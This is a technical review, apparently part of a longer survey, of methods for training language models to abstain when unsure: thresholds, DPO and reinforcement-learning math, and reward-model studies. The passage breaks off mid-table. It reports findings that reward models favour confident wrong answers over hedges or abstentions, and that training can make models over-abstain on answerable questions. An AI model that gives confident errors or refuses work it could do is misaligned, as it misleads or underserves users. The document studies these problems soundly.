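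The sweep used fine-tuning, but training on preference pairs built from the same labels would presumably shift the results in the same direction, because raising the threshold replaces pairs that favour answering with pairs that favour abstaining.

A labelling threshold of 0.75 doesn't produce an answering threshold of 0.75, because the labelling threshold applies to each question's sampled answers, while the model's decision depends on which questions it can tell apart. Suppose a model always gets one kind of question right and another kind wrong, but can't tell the two kinds apart. If 60% of the questions are of the first kind, then 60% get the label "known" at any labelling threshold, even 1.0. Answering is the more common target, so a fine-tuned model that gives its most likely response will answer every question and be right 60% of the time. Under the +1, 0, −3 scale, it should have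 abstained on all of them.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

The labels also determine how cautious the model will be after training, so someone playing a quiz gets the same level of caution as someone checking a drug dose. A confidence threshold in the prompt would let each user choose that level.

Stating a threshold in the prompt does little in small open models. Moon tested 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on short factual questions. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points.

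The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that the four frontier models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. The Qwen model in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* also used the threshold it was given, but gave it too little weight relative to its own confidence. It abstained too often when its confidence was very low and answered too often when its confidence was high.

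In 2024, Cheng and colleagues trained a model to follow a stated confidence level, using hindsight instruction relabelling. They pooled their ten datasets and put a sentence before each question giving the model's "knowledge expression confidence level", set to 1.1 minus the dataset's labelling threshold. The strictest dataset therefore had a level of 0.1, and the most lenient had 1.0. An eleventh dataset, with a level of 0, contained only abstentions. The same mixed question could have an answer as its target at one level and an abstention at another. They trained the model on all eleven datasets by ordinary fine-tuning.

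At the strictest threshold, the relabelled model answered 27.4% of TriviaQA questions correctly and rightly declined 48.6%. A model fine-tuned only for that threshold got 28.6% and 46.2%. The single model also roughly matched the separate ones at the other thresholds, so users could choose how cautious it was with little loss in performance. But the thresholds tested were the same ones used in training, so a model could do well by learning a separate response pattern for each.

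Moon's training experiment suggests this is a real concern. A version of OLMo 3 7B trained on about 2,300 trivia questions, with the scoring rule stated at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 and none at 0.9. At 0.3, a threshold not used in training, it should have answered more than at 0.5, but it answered only 17%. Training on four thresholds corrected the order, and the model answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. The behaviour was still fragile. When "Keep your reply to a few words." came before the question, both versions answered at least 93% of questions at a stated threshold of 0.75.

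He and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 maths and general-knowledge questions, with a target accuracy between 0 and 0.9 in each prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from 68% to 81%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The model did use the target, but at 0.9 its accuracy fell short. It did worst on SimpleQA Verified, where it could answer fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted there was 38 points below the target on average.

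Their explanation for an earlier method's failure shows how training can discard the size of a penalty and keep only the order. The earlier method used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Most groups had only one or two distinct rewards. If a share $\rho$ of the responses gets the higher of two rewards, the standardized values are

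$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

If three of the ten responses in a group abstain and seven are wrong, each abstention gets about +1.53 and each error about −0.65, whether the penalty for an error is one point or nine. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and those groups were rare.

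He and colleagues therefore removed the division. Errors at high targets then had very large effects, because the penalty is 9 points at a target of 0.9 and grows without limit as the target approaches 1. To limit these effects, they multiplied all three rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and raised $b$ from 0 to 1 during training. For every $b$, this factor leaves a perfect decision-maker's threshold unchanged, but it does affect what a real model learns. With $b$ fixed at 1 from the start, the model abstained about equally often at every target.

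### Weighting the pairs by confidence

InBoL, the method that Wang and colleagues applied to image questions, adjusts how strongly each pair counts. Let $k_x$ be the share of correct samples for question $x$. With $s_\theta$ as the DPO score, the loss for a mixed question is

$$\mathcal{L}_x = -k_x \log \sigma\big(s_\theta(\text{correct}) - s_\theta(\text{wrong})\big) - (1-k_x)\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(\text{abstention}) - s_\theta(\text{wrong})\big)$$

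The first term rewards the model for scoring the correct answer above the wrong one, and its weight grows with the model's success rate. The second does the same for the abstention, and its weight grows with the model's failure rate. For question B, the correct-answer pair has a weight of 0.6 and the abstention pair 0.4. For the dwarf question, which the model gets right three times in ten, the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Known and unknown questions have only one pair each, so both terms use that pair, and because the weights add up to one, the formula reduces to the ordinary DPO loss.

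Wang and colleagues included this loss in their comparison of pairs for mixed questions. The first three rows of the table use ordinary DPO, and all figures are averages for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the four benchmarks outside its training data. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it uses the +1, 0, −1 scale.

| Pairs for mixed questions | Correct | Abstained | Score |
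|---|---|---|---|
| abstention ≻ wrong | 50.30% | 29.46% | 30.06 |
| correct ≻ wrong | 55.08% | 18.62% | 28.78 |
| both, unweighted | 52.88% | 20.35% | 26.11 |
| both, weighted by confidence | 52.68% | 26.35% | 31.71 |

Weighting barely changed accuracy compared with the unweighted version but raised abstention by six points, so nearly all the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers. The untrained model never abstained on these benchmarks and averaged 17.9 on the same score.

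Which method scores best depends on the missing number, the penalty for a wrong answer. If the penalty is below about 0.45 points, the correct-answer pair alone scores best, because its additional right answers outweigh its additional errors. Above about 3.3 points, the abstention pair alone is best. The weighted loss leads in between, where the confidence thresholds for answering run from roughly 0.31 to 0.77. This range is wide, but some of the leads are small. On test questions similar to the training data, the weighted loss scored 28.5 and the correct-answer pair alone 28.3. With the 13-billion-parameter model on questions outside the training data, the weighted loss scored 32.5 and the unweighted pairs 31.2.

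It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the confidence scores. The weights add up to one, so each mixed question counts as a single pair, whereas unweighted training can count it as two. Giving both pairs a fixed weight of 0.5 would separate the effect of the scores from the effect of counting each question once, but the comparison doesn't include that version.

The loss doesn't set an answering threshold either, because neither of its terms compares a correct answer with an abstention. The terms have equal weight at a success rate of 0.5, but that doesn't make 0.5 the threshold. How often the model answers a mixed question still depends on what it learns from the known and unknown ones, and so on the cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.2 and how many questions fall on each side.

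### When is a wrong answer better than silence?

All these methods assume that an abstention is better than an error. Wang and colleagues argue that users want this order because an abstention is unhelpful but prevents misinformation, while a wrong answer misleads. Their argument is convincing when the user will act on an answer they can't check, but weaker when checking is quick. A programmer who will immediately test a suggested line of code loses a few seconds if it is wrong and gets nothing from "I don't know".

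In the formula, if an error is no worse than an abstention, then $w \ge a$, so the threshold is zero or below and the model should always answer. Behaviour changes gradually as the scores approach that point. If an error loses 0.05 points and a correct answer earns 1, the threshold is below 5%. A developer who ranks errors slightly below abstentions when they are really slightly better will lose few useful answers, provided the penalty is small. With a penalty of three points, the same ranking mistake would make the model abstain whenever it is less than 75% sure. He and colleagues let users remove the penalty by setting a target of 0, which makes errors and abstentions equal. They used this target for a tenth of their training examples so that the model would learn to answer everything on request.

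### Partly right and hedged answers

Some wrong answers are also close to right. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the question is how many suitcases in a photo have tags, and the reference answer is four. The original LLaVA model answers three, while the model trained with preference pairs replies that it can't help. The trained model scores higher under a three-level reward, but a user who wanted a rough idea would probably have preferred "three".

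Partial credit can reverse the decision to answer or abstain. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of giving the exact count, a 60% chance of being one off and a 10% chance of being far off. If being one off earns half a point on the +1, 0, −1 scale, answering has an expected score of $0.3 + 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.5$, so the model should answer. If the grader treats every miss as an error, the expected score is $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$, and the model learns to abstain. In general, a model should answer when the expected value of answering exceeds the value of abstaining. The formula with a single $p$ applies only when there are two possible results.

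A hedged wrong answer, such as "Probably Thorin Oakenshield, but I'm not sure", does less harm than the same claim without a warning. Three-level training counts both as wrong, so the model gets no credit for adding the warning. More levels would help, but each would need its own score and a grader that could recognize it reliably. Even telling answers from abstentions is hard. When Moon's prompts stated the rule without telling models how to abstain, a simpler program that checked only the first sentence missed well over a third of the replies that the main grader counted as abstentions.

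Developers could record a tie when a comparison has no clear winner. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the Bradley-Terry model with two extensions that allow ties. In Rao and Kupper's version, the first of two responses wins with probability $\sigma(d - \alpha)$, where $d$ is its score minus the second's and $\alpha$ is a positive margin, so a response is likely to win only if its score is higher by more than $\alpha$. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha = \log 3$, so two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Training on pairs marked as ties pushes $d$ towards zero.

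In the translation and summarization experiments, adding near-equal pairs to ordinary DPO made results worse because the loss treated a trivial difference as a real preference. The versions with ties could use those pairs without losing quality. The experiments didn't test abstentions, but a mixed question whose success rate is close to the answering threshold is a natural candidate for a tie, since answering and abstaining then have nearly the same expected score. DPO scores measure change from the reference model, so a tie would teach the model to keep the balance between answering and abstaining that it had after the warm-up, which is sensible only if that balance was about right.

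### Should the order depend on the question?

A fixed order also puts every abstention above every error, even an abstention on a question the model could have answered. Cheng and colleagues' main measure scores that kind of abstention the same as an error. It gives credit only for correct answers and for abstentions on questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

For a known question, a correct answer scores 1, and an abstention or an error scores 0. The threshold formula then gives a threshold of 0, so the model should always try to answer. For an unknown question, a correct answer or an abstention scores 1 and an error scores 0. This gives a threshold of 1, so the model can never gain by answering. Whether the model should answer therefore depends only on the question's label. With a labelling threshold of 0.5, question B is known and the model should always answer it. With a labelling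 threshold of 1.0, B is unknown and the model should abstain, although its chance of being right hasn't changed.

The two approaches agree when the labels are perfect. If a model never gets a known question wrong or an unknown one right, each over-abstention or error lowers the score by one point under either measure. In the invented example of 100 questions, the trained model has 5 over-abstentions and 15 errors. It scores 80 on Cheng and colleagues' measure and 30 on the +1, 0, −1 scale, and the gap of 50 equals the number of unknown questions. The measures can disagree about which version of a model is better only because of questions that the model sometimes gets right.

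The best argument for letting the ranking depend on the question is that "I don't know" is misleading when the model could have answered correctly. A developer might also want to discourage over-abstention strongly, since a model can otherwise avoid every penalty by always abstaining. But Wang and colleagues point out that the limits of a model's knowledge are hard to locate and differ between models, so scores based on them are hard to compare. A fixed scale needs only the response and the reference answer. It also suits users better, because they can look elsewhere after an abstention, whether or not the model could have answered, but may never discover a confident error.

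The case for the fixed order is stronger when scoring individual responses. The order already discourages over-abstention, because a model that abstains on a question it would get right loses the full gap between $c$ and $a$. If errors matter more on some questions than on others, a developer can keep the order and change the penalty, for example to set a threshold of 0.95 for a medical question and 0.2 for a pub quiz question. The order needs to change only where even a wrong answer has some use, as with the suitcases or the line of code.

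## How does DPO shift probability between answering and abstaining?

DPO's loss can have a minimum that implies an answering threshold, even though DPO has no reward scale to set one. In a simplified case, the threshold depends on the mix of preference pairs, how often the reference model abstains, and $\beta$.

### The best margin for a given mix of pairs

Suppose a developer samples ten answers to each question and pairs each answer with an abstention, which ranks below a correct answer and above a wrong one. The model gets Question B right six times in ten, so that question gives six pairs that favour answering and four that favour abstaining. To penalise errors more heavily, the developer can count each pair that favours abstaining $k$ times.

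Now treat all answers as one class and all abstentions as another. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the DPO score of answering minus the DPO score of abstaining. For questions that the model answers correctly with probability $p$, the average loss is

$$L(m) = -p \log \sigma(m) - k(1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

The first term falls as the margin grows and the second rises. The slope of $\log\sigma(m)$ is $\sigma(-m)$, so the loss is lowest where

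$$p\,\sigma(-m) = k(1-p)\,\sigma(m)$$

Since $\sigma(m)/\sigma(-m) = e^m$, the best margin is

$$m^* = \log\frac{p}{k(1-p)}$$

For question B, the margin is about 0.41 when $k=1$ and −0.69 when $k=3$. It is zero at $p = k/(1+k)$, which is 0.5 for $k=1$ and 0.75 for $k=3$. These are also the answering thresholds when each error loses one or three points, so $k$ acts as the penalty per error, which a ranking alone does not specify.

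A theorem in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how training approaches this point. A small DPO step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the model's current scores imply, and lowers it if the response wins less often. The probability stops changing when the actual and implied win rates match. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) uses a version of the loss in which a pair's label can be a probability $q$ instead of a definite winner. Setting $q = p/(p + k(1-p))$ gives the same best margin.

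The derivation needs several assumptions. The probability $p$ has to describe a group of questions that the model can't tell apart. On a single training question there is no tradeoff, because "Gimli" always beats the abstention and "Thorin Oakenshield" always loses to it, so a model that memorised the question could satisfy every pair by answering "Gimli". The model must also be able to set the margin for each group separately. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out that DPO relies on a link between rewards and best policies that holds for a tabular model, one with a separate adjustable probability for every response to every prompt. In a real network, a change made for one question affects others. The algebra is also easier with only two classes. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds that with many possible responses, the DPO optimum generally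 has no explicit formula. Finally, the formula describes where training would end up, which may be far from where the developer stops it.

### Adding the reference model

A margin of zero doesn't mean that the model answers half the time, because DPO scores measure change from the reference model. With two classes, the margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log-odds of answering, so

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{answer})}{\pi_\theta(\text{abstain})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{answer})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{abstain})} + \frac{m^*}{\beta}$$

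A reference model that abstains 2% of the time answers with odds of 49 to 1, or log-odds of about 3.89. After training, abstaining is likelier than answering only if the margin from the pairs is below $-3.89\beta$. With $k=1$, this means $p$ must be below about 0.40 when $\beta=0.1$ and below 0.125 when $\beta=0.5$. In the second case, the model would usually still answer a question that it gets right one time in seven.

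If the reference model's odds of answering are $O$, the switch happens at $p = k/(k + O^\beta)$. The table gives some values.

| Reference model abstains | $k=1$, $\beta=0.1$ | $k=1$, $\beta=0.5$ | $k=3$, $\beta=0.1$ | $k=3$, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One time in a million | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.43 | 0.003 |
| 2% of the time | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
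| 80% of the time | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

A developer who sets $k=3$ wants the model to answer only when it is at least 75% sure. With the 2% reference model and the same pairs and weights, the trained model would answer question B about 5% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.1 and about 92% of the time if $\beta$ is 0.5.

The value of $\beta$ also determines how sharply the model switches between abstaining and answering. If the reference odds are even and $k=1$, the model would answer question B 98% of the time with $\beta=0.1$, 69% with $\beta=0.5$ and 60% with $\beta=1$. A small $\beta$ therefore produces something close to a threshold, while a large one leaves a wide band of questions that the model sometimes answers and sometimes declines.

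A small $\beta$ lets the model drift far from the reference model based on little evidence. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) concludes that DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid overfitting, but that this biases the model towards the reference model. If the reference is an ordinary chat model, the bias preserves its habit of always answering.

### Why recipes warm up first

A warm-up reduces this bias by changing the reference model, so $\beta$ can stay the same. When the reference model gives even odds of answering and abstaining, the switch falls at $k/(1+k)$ for any $\beta$. Cheng and colleagues used their warmed-up model as the reference, with $\beta=0.1$. Without the warm-up, the top row of the table is probably a better guide than the second, since a chat model may give a particular abstention sentence a tiny probability.

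The switch for $k=1$ also stays at 0.5 if the warm-up teaches the model to answer each kind of question exactly as often as it would be right. The odds of answering therefore don't have to be even on every question, and a good warm-up will already have taught the model to answer some kinds more often than others. An overcautious warm-up causes the opposite problem, as the bottom row shows, and a larger $\beta$ then preserves the excess caution.

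Rare abstentions cause another difficulty. On a known question, the recipe rejects an abstention that an untrained model would almost never have produced. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, calls such a response an easy negative. The loss on the pair is already small, but the push against the rejected response can still be disproportionately large and noisy. This causes a squeezing effect, in which training drains probability from every response except the model's most confident one, as *MaPPO* (2025) describes it. That response is probably right on a known question, but if the effect carries over to unknown questions, it favours confident wrong answers.

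There is also evidence that preference pairs are poor at teaching a new form of response. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) wanted a model to write out its reasoning in a fixed format before answering factual questions. With DPO alone, the model had trouble keeping to the format, even after they added pairs about formatting. Fine-tuning the model before DPO solved the problem. An abstention is much simpler than a chain of reasoning, but it is equally new to a model that has hardly ever produced one.

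### What changes when each question has one label

In Cheng and colleagues' recipe, each question has a single label, so all of its pairs rank answering and abstaining in the same order, and only one of the two terms in the loss remains. For a known question, that term is $-\log\sigma(m)$, which keeps falling as the margin $m$ grows, without reaching a minimum.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains that if one response always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model needs an infinite gap between their rewards, and the best policy gives the loser zero probability, however strong the KL penalty is. Small samples often make a response look as if it always wins. A response with a true win rate of 80% will win three comparisons in a row about half the time.

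In practice, developers stop training long before the margin becomes infinite, so the margin depends on the stopping time, the learning rate and $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues show that the strength of each update is proportional to $\beta\,\sigma(-d)$, where $d$ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The factor $\sigma(-d)$ starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.27 when $d$ reaches 1. At that point, the log-odds have moved by 10 if $\beta=0.1$ but by only 2 if $\beta=0.5$, so a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move much further before the updates fade. Cheng and colleagues trained for one pass over the data at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ and kept the checkpoint that did best on a held-out tenth of the pairs. Those settings helped determine how cautious their model became, even though they aren't obviously related to caution.

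Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimization (IPO), which sets a finite target for how far each pair should move the log-odds from the reference model. For a pair with a firm label, the target is $1/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\tau=0.1$, the target is 5, enough to lower the 2% reference model's answer rate from 98% to about 25%. Their experiments used simple choice problems, not language models or abstentions.

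The two-class formula is still useful with hard labels. In a single pass at a low learning rate, a model is unlikely to memorise each question, so labels on questions that it can't tell apart will partly average out. The formula then depends on the share of questions labelled "known" rather than the share of correct answers. If all ten samples must be right for a question to be labelled "known", questions that the model gets right 90% of the time receive that label only about 35% of the time. The best margin is $\log(0.35/0.65) \approx -0.62$, so at even reference odds the model learns to decline these questions.

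The model switches between answering and abstaining where $p^{10} = 0.5$, at about $p = 0.93$. With a pair for every sample, the developer would need $k \approx 14$ to make the model equally cautious. The real figure is probably somewhat lower, because the recipe needs a wrong answer to reject, and a question the model gets right 90% of the time will sometimes not produce one.

### Where the probability goes

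Treating all answers as one class hides a weakness in the loss. The loss compares the abstention with only one particular wrong answer, so it can fall even when the abstention becomes less likely. In the earlier example, the abstention started at 0.01 and "Thorin Oakenshield" at 0.40, and moving them to 0.10 and 0.20 reduced the loss to 0.55. Suppose training instead lowers the abstention to 0.005 and "Thorin Oakenshield" to 0.004. The loss falls further, to about 0.52, although the abstention is half as likely as it was at the start. The probability these two responses lost, about 0.40, has gone to other responses, possibly including "Balin", another dwarf from *The Hobbit*.

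*Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the general point that DPO can reduce its loss by driving the probability of the rejected response towards zero, regardless of what happens to the chosen one. Tests that measure only the gap between the two responses therefore can't show whether the chosen one became more likely. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), Ministral-8B ranked the better response higher in 56.4% of pairs on one legal test set before training, 58.3% after supervised fine-tuning and 91.7% after DPO on the same data. On a second set, the figures were 56.8%, 60.3% and 72.7%. DPO clearly widened the gap, but these scores don't measure how often the model would produce the better response.

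The chosen response can become less likely during successful training, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This can happen even with one prompt and one-word responses. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. They attribute this to the two responses having similar internal representations, so that the effects of raising one and lowering the other mostly cancel out, and the remaining change can favour a response with the opposite meaning.

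Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals, but displacement cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most pairs ranked one refusal above another. When one response refused and the other complied, the two were generally less similar by the researchers' measure, and so less likely to cause displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar responses raised the refusal rate.

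That is mostly good for abstention training, because an answer and an abstention are very different responses. Pairs that rank a correct answer above a wrong one carry more risk because the two can be very similar. For example, they may be identical except that one names "Gimli" and the other "Thorin Oakenshield", both of whom are dwarves. *Rejection Improves Reliability* and InBoL both use such pairs for mixed questions.

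Abstention pairs have a different problem, because a fixed abstention sentence is the chosen response for every unknown question and the rejected response for every known one. Razin and colleagues show that a chosen response loses more probability when it is also the rejected response for other prompts. Thousands of pairs push the abstention sentence's probability in opposite directions, and the model has to learn from them when to use it.

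The fine-tuning warm-up may also contribute to displacement. *From r to Q* (2024) argues that if the reference model has already been fitted to the chosen responses, their average probability should fall during DPO, because almost any change to the model worsens that fit. The paper found little trend when the model hadn't been fine-tuned beforehand. The argument applies only partly to Cheng and colleagues' recipe, where the pairs use new questions and the chosen answers are only the samples that were correct. Fine-tuning also can't be the only cause, since Razin and colleagues found similar falls in models that had skipped it. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the falls on test data as well as on the training pairs.

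### Garbled abstentions and the supervised term

The fine-tuning term that Cheng and colleagues added to stop garbled abstentions has a weight, $\alpha$, in the combined loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

They don't establish why the sentence broke down, but its double role could plausibly explain it. After a warm-up, the later words of the sentence are nearly certain once the model has begun it, so DPO can hardly raise their probability on unknown questions. DPO can still lower their probability on known questions, because making any word unlikely makes the whole sentence unlikely. If that change spreads to unknown questions, the model begins the abstention sentence and then departs from its wording.

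The supervised term counteracts this directly. *3D-Properties* (2024) shows that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the DPO loss stops raising the chosen response's probability, while the supervised term keeps raising it.

At the labelling threshold of 1.0, $\alpha=0.01$ gave the best result, with 77.9% of questions answered correctly or rightly declined. Larger values did slightly worse, with 76.7% at $\alpha=0.1$ and 75.7% at $\alpha=1$. At the threshold of 0.5, every value tested lowered this percentage by about two points.

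In the two-class picture with $k=1$, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone would teach the model to answer a group of questions with probability $p$, as DPO does at $\beta=1$ with even reference odds. A large $\alpha$ would therefore make the switch between abstaining and answering less sharp than a small $\beta$ otherwise makes it. This may be one reason that giving the supervised term more weight didn't help. Razin and colleagues also found that a supervised term prevented the fall in refusals, but that removing the most similar pairs raised the refusal rate further.

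### When abstention spreads to other questions

The clearest test of DPO with abstentions as the chosen response comes from machine unlearning, which tries to stop a model from revealing particular information. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) selected 20 real people about whom Llama-3-8B-Instruct had extensive knowledge, with 20 questions on each. They used DPO to rank sentences such as "I don't know" above the model's own answers. To protect the model's other knowledge, they also fine-tuned it on answers about different people.

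The model stopped answering far more questions than Yuan and colleagues intended. Its score on questions about people outside both groups fell from 0.61 to zero, and its TriviaQA accuracy fell from 51% to 9%. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped only from 64% to 62%, so it hadn't lost its general abilities. The researchers suspect it became much worse at short factual questions because those questions looked too much like the ones in training.

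None of Yuan and colleagues' DPO pairs favoured answering. The fine-tuning on other people reinforced the right answers but did nothing to make the abstention less likely on those questions. They therefore designed a loss that ranks the answer above the abstention on questions the model should keep answering. When they fine-tuned on abstentions with the usual protection, the score on other people also fell to zero and TriviaQA accuracy was 25%. With the new loss, the score was 0.53 and accuracy was 34%.

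The pairs that rank a correct answer above an abstention serve the same purpose in abstention training, so developers need to include them. Unlearning is an extreme case, however, because the model knew the answers it was learning to withhold and couldn't use any internal signal of uncertainty to tell those questions from the rest.

In longer answers, a model can avoid errors by leaving things out. Chen and colleagues built DPO pairs from ten sampled responses per prompt, preferring the response in each pair with the larger share of correct claims. These responses tend to be shorter because they contain fewer false statements, so DPO trained the model to write much shorter answers. To prevent this, the researchers kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by no more than 10%.

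That filter would remove most pairs between a paragraph and a one-line abstention. In abstention recipes, length alone doesn't predict the winner, because the short response wins on unknown questions and loses on known ones. This is a partial safeguard, and it weakens as the mix becomes lopsided. If the abstention wins in four out of five pairs, a model can rank most pairs correctly by preferring the shorter response.

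## Can a reward model learn when abstaining is better?

A reward model trained on preference pairs can score new responses. That helps only if it scores an abstention above a wrong answer, and reward models trained on ordinary preference data often score the wrong answer higher.

*Rejection Improves Reliability* tested this in 2024 with a reward model that started as a copy of Llama 2 7B and learned from general comparisons of more and less helpful responses. On arithmetic questions that the language model couldn't answer, the reward model scored the abstention above the wrong answer in 49.9% of pairs, no better than chance. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it did so in only 27.3%. On GSM8K problems that the language model could solve, it scored the correct answer above the abstention in 95.0% of pairs, but a reward model that always prefers any answer to an abstention would get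 all of those pairs right and all of the others wrong.

### The bias in newer reward models

In 2026, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* tested reward models on questions whose accompanying documents didn't contain the answer, so abstaining was the better response. Skywork-Reward-8B preferred the abstention in 2.0% of pairs, Selene-1-Mini-8B in 32.0% and SFR-Judge-8B in 50.0%. Each figure comes from only about 50 pairs, but 2.0% is still far below chance. Training can correct the bias. After DPO on pairs that included abstentions, Ministral-8B went from 30.0% to 78.0%, and it also preferred an answer more often when the documents contained one, rising from 74.4% to 93.0%.

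Reward models also penalize answers that merely express doubt. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a high confidence score to one copy of a response and a low confidence score to another. The reward models consistently preferred the confident copy, even when the response was bad. Leng and colleagues also found that language models stated higher confidence after preference training, which this bias could explain.

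*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of five reward models, which added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some responses. A good reward model should prefer a wrong answer with this warning to the same answer without it. The model at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 0.7% of cases on maths questions and in no more than 10% on any of the four test sets. On MMLU, it preferred a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one only 46.3% of the time. Across all five models, hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The one exception to the pattern for wrong answers was a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on one test set.

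Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty for hedging without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations on hedged answers and on plain answers, took the difference between the two averages as a direction, and subtracted that direction from the activations before computing the score. The Skywork model's penalty fell from 27.1 points to 0.8, and the five models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

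After the correction, the Skywork model preferred the plain correct answer to the hedged one on 65.4% of the MMLU questions where it ranked the plain answers correctly, but on only 33.7% of those where it ranked them wrongly. Before the correction, both figures were above 98%. The reward model apparently had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but its general preference for confident wording outweighed it. But a hedged answer still gives an answer, so the same correction might do little for abstentions.

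### Knowledge feedback in three steps

*Rejection Improves Reliability* proposes reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback, which has three steps. The first builds preference pairs, using correctness for arithmetic and agreement for GSM8K. The second trains the general reward model on these pairs for two more passes.

The third step trains the language model against this reward model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. In this step, the maths experiment used 3,000 arithmetic prompts and 1,000 GSM8K prompts.

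The table shows how often the reward model ranked a pair correctly after the second step. For known questions, each pair contains a correct answer and an abstention. For unknown questions, each pair contains an abstention and a wrong answer.

| Training data | Arithmetic, known | Arithmetic, unknown | GSM8K, known | GSM8K, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General comparisons only | 73.9% | 49.9% | 95.0% | 27.3% |
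| With GSM8K pairs | 60.7% | 41.5% | 42.9% | 56.3% |
| With arithmetic pairs | 90.3% | 83.0% | 91.6% | 41.6% |
| With both | 88.4% | 84.7% | 70.6% | 64.9% |

On arithmetic, the full set of pairs improved accuracy on both unknown and known questions. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy on unknown questions by almost 38 points but lowered it on known ones by 24.

Much of the GSM8K change was a general shift towards abstaining. If a reward model preferred answers equally often on known and unknown questions, its two percentages would add up to 100. The general model's GSM8K percentages add up to 122. With only the GSM8K pairs, the sum is 99, so the reward model could no longer tell known from unknown questions. The sum is 133 with only the arithmetic pairs and 136 with both sets. The arithmetic pairs therefore provided nearly all the improvement in judgement, while the noisier GSM8K pairs mainly made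 the reward model favour abstention more often.

On mixed questions, which pair a correct answer with a wrong one, accuracy with both sets of pairs also rose on arithmetic, from 55.5% to 76.4%, but fell on GSM8K, from 73.0% to 69.1%.

The reward model's final scores also imply a threshold for answering, although nobody chooses it. Suppose the reward model gives "Gimli" a score of 2, the abstention 0 and "Thorin Oakenshield" −1. By the formula for three fixed scores, the language model should answer when its chance of being right is above $1/3$. If more training on the same pairs lowers the wrong answer's score to −3 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the threshold rises to $3/5$. Since widening the gaps between scores keeps lowering the loss, the amount of reward-model training can change how cautious the language model becomes.

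This assumes that the reward model gives "Gimli" and "Thorin Oakenshield" different scores. If it gives both answers the same score, the chance of being right no longer affects the calculation, and the language model should answer whenever that score is higher than the score for abstaining.

### What knowledge feedback did to Llama 2

The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B after the third step. "General reward model" means PPO with the reward model trained without abstention pairs. The paper tested the fixed reward of +1, 0 and −1 only in the maths experiment.

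| Version | Arithmetic: correct | Wrong | Answered accuracy | TriviaQA: correct | Wrong | Answered accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.1% | 59.4% | 37.8% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 60.2% |
| Cautious system prompt | 24.1% | 31.0% | 43.7% | 42.4% | 36.3% | 53.9% |
| General reward model | 27.4% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 51.7% | 36.7% | 58.5% |
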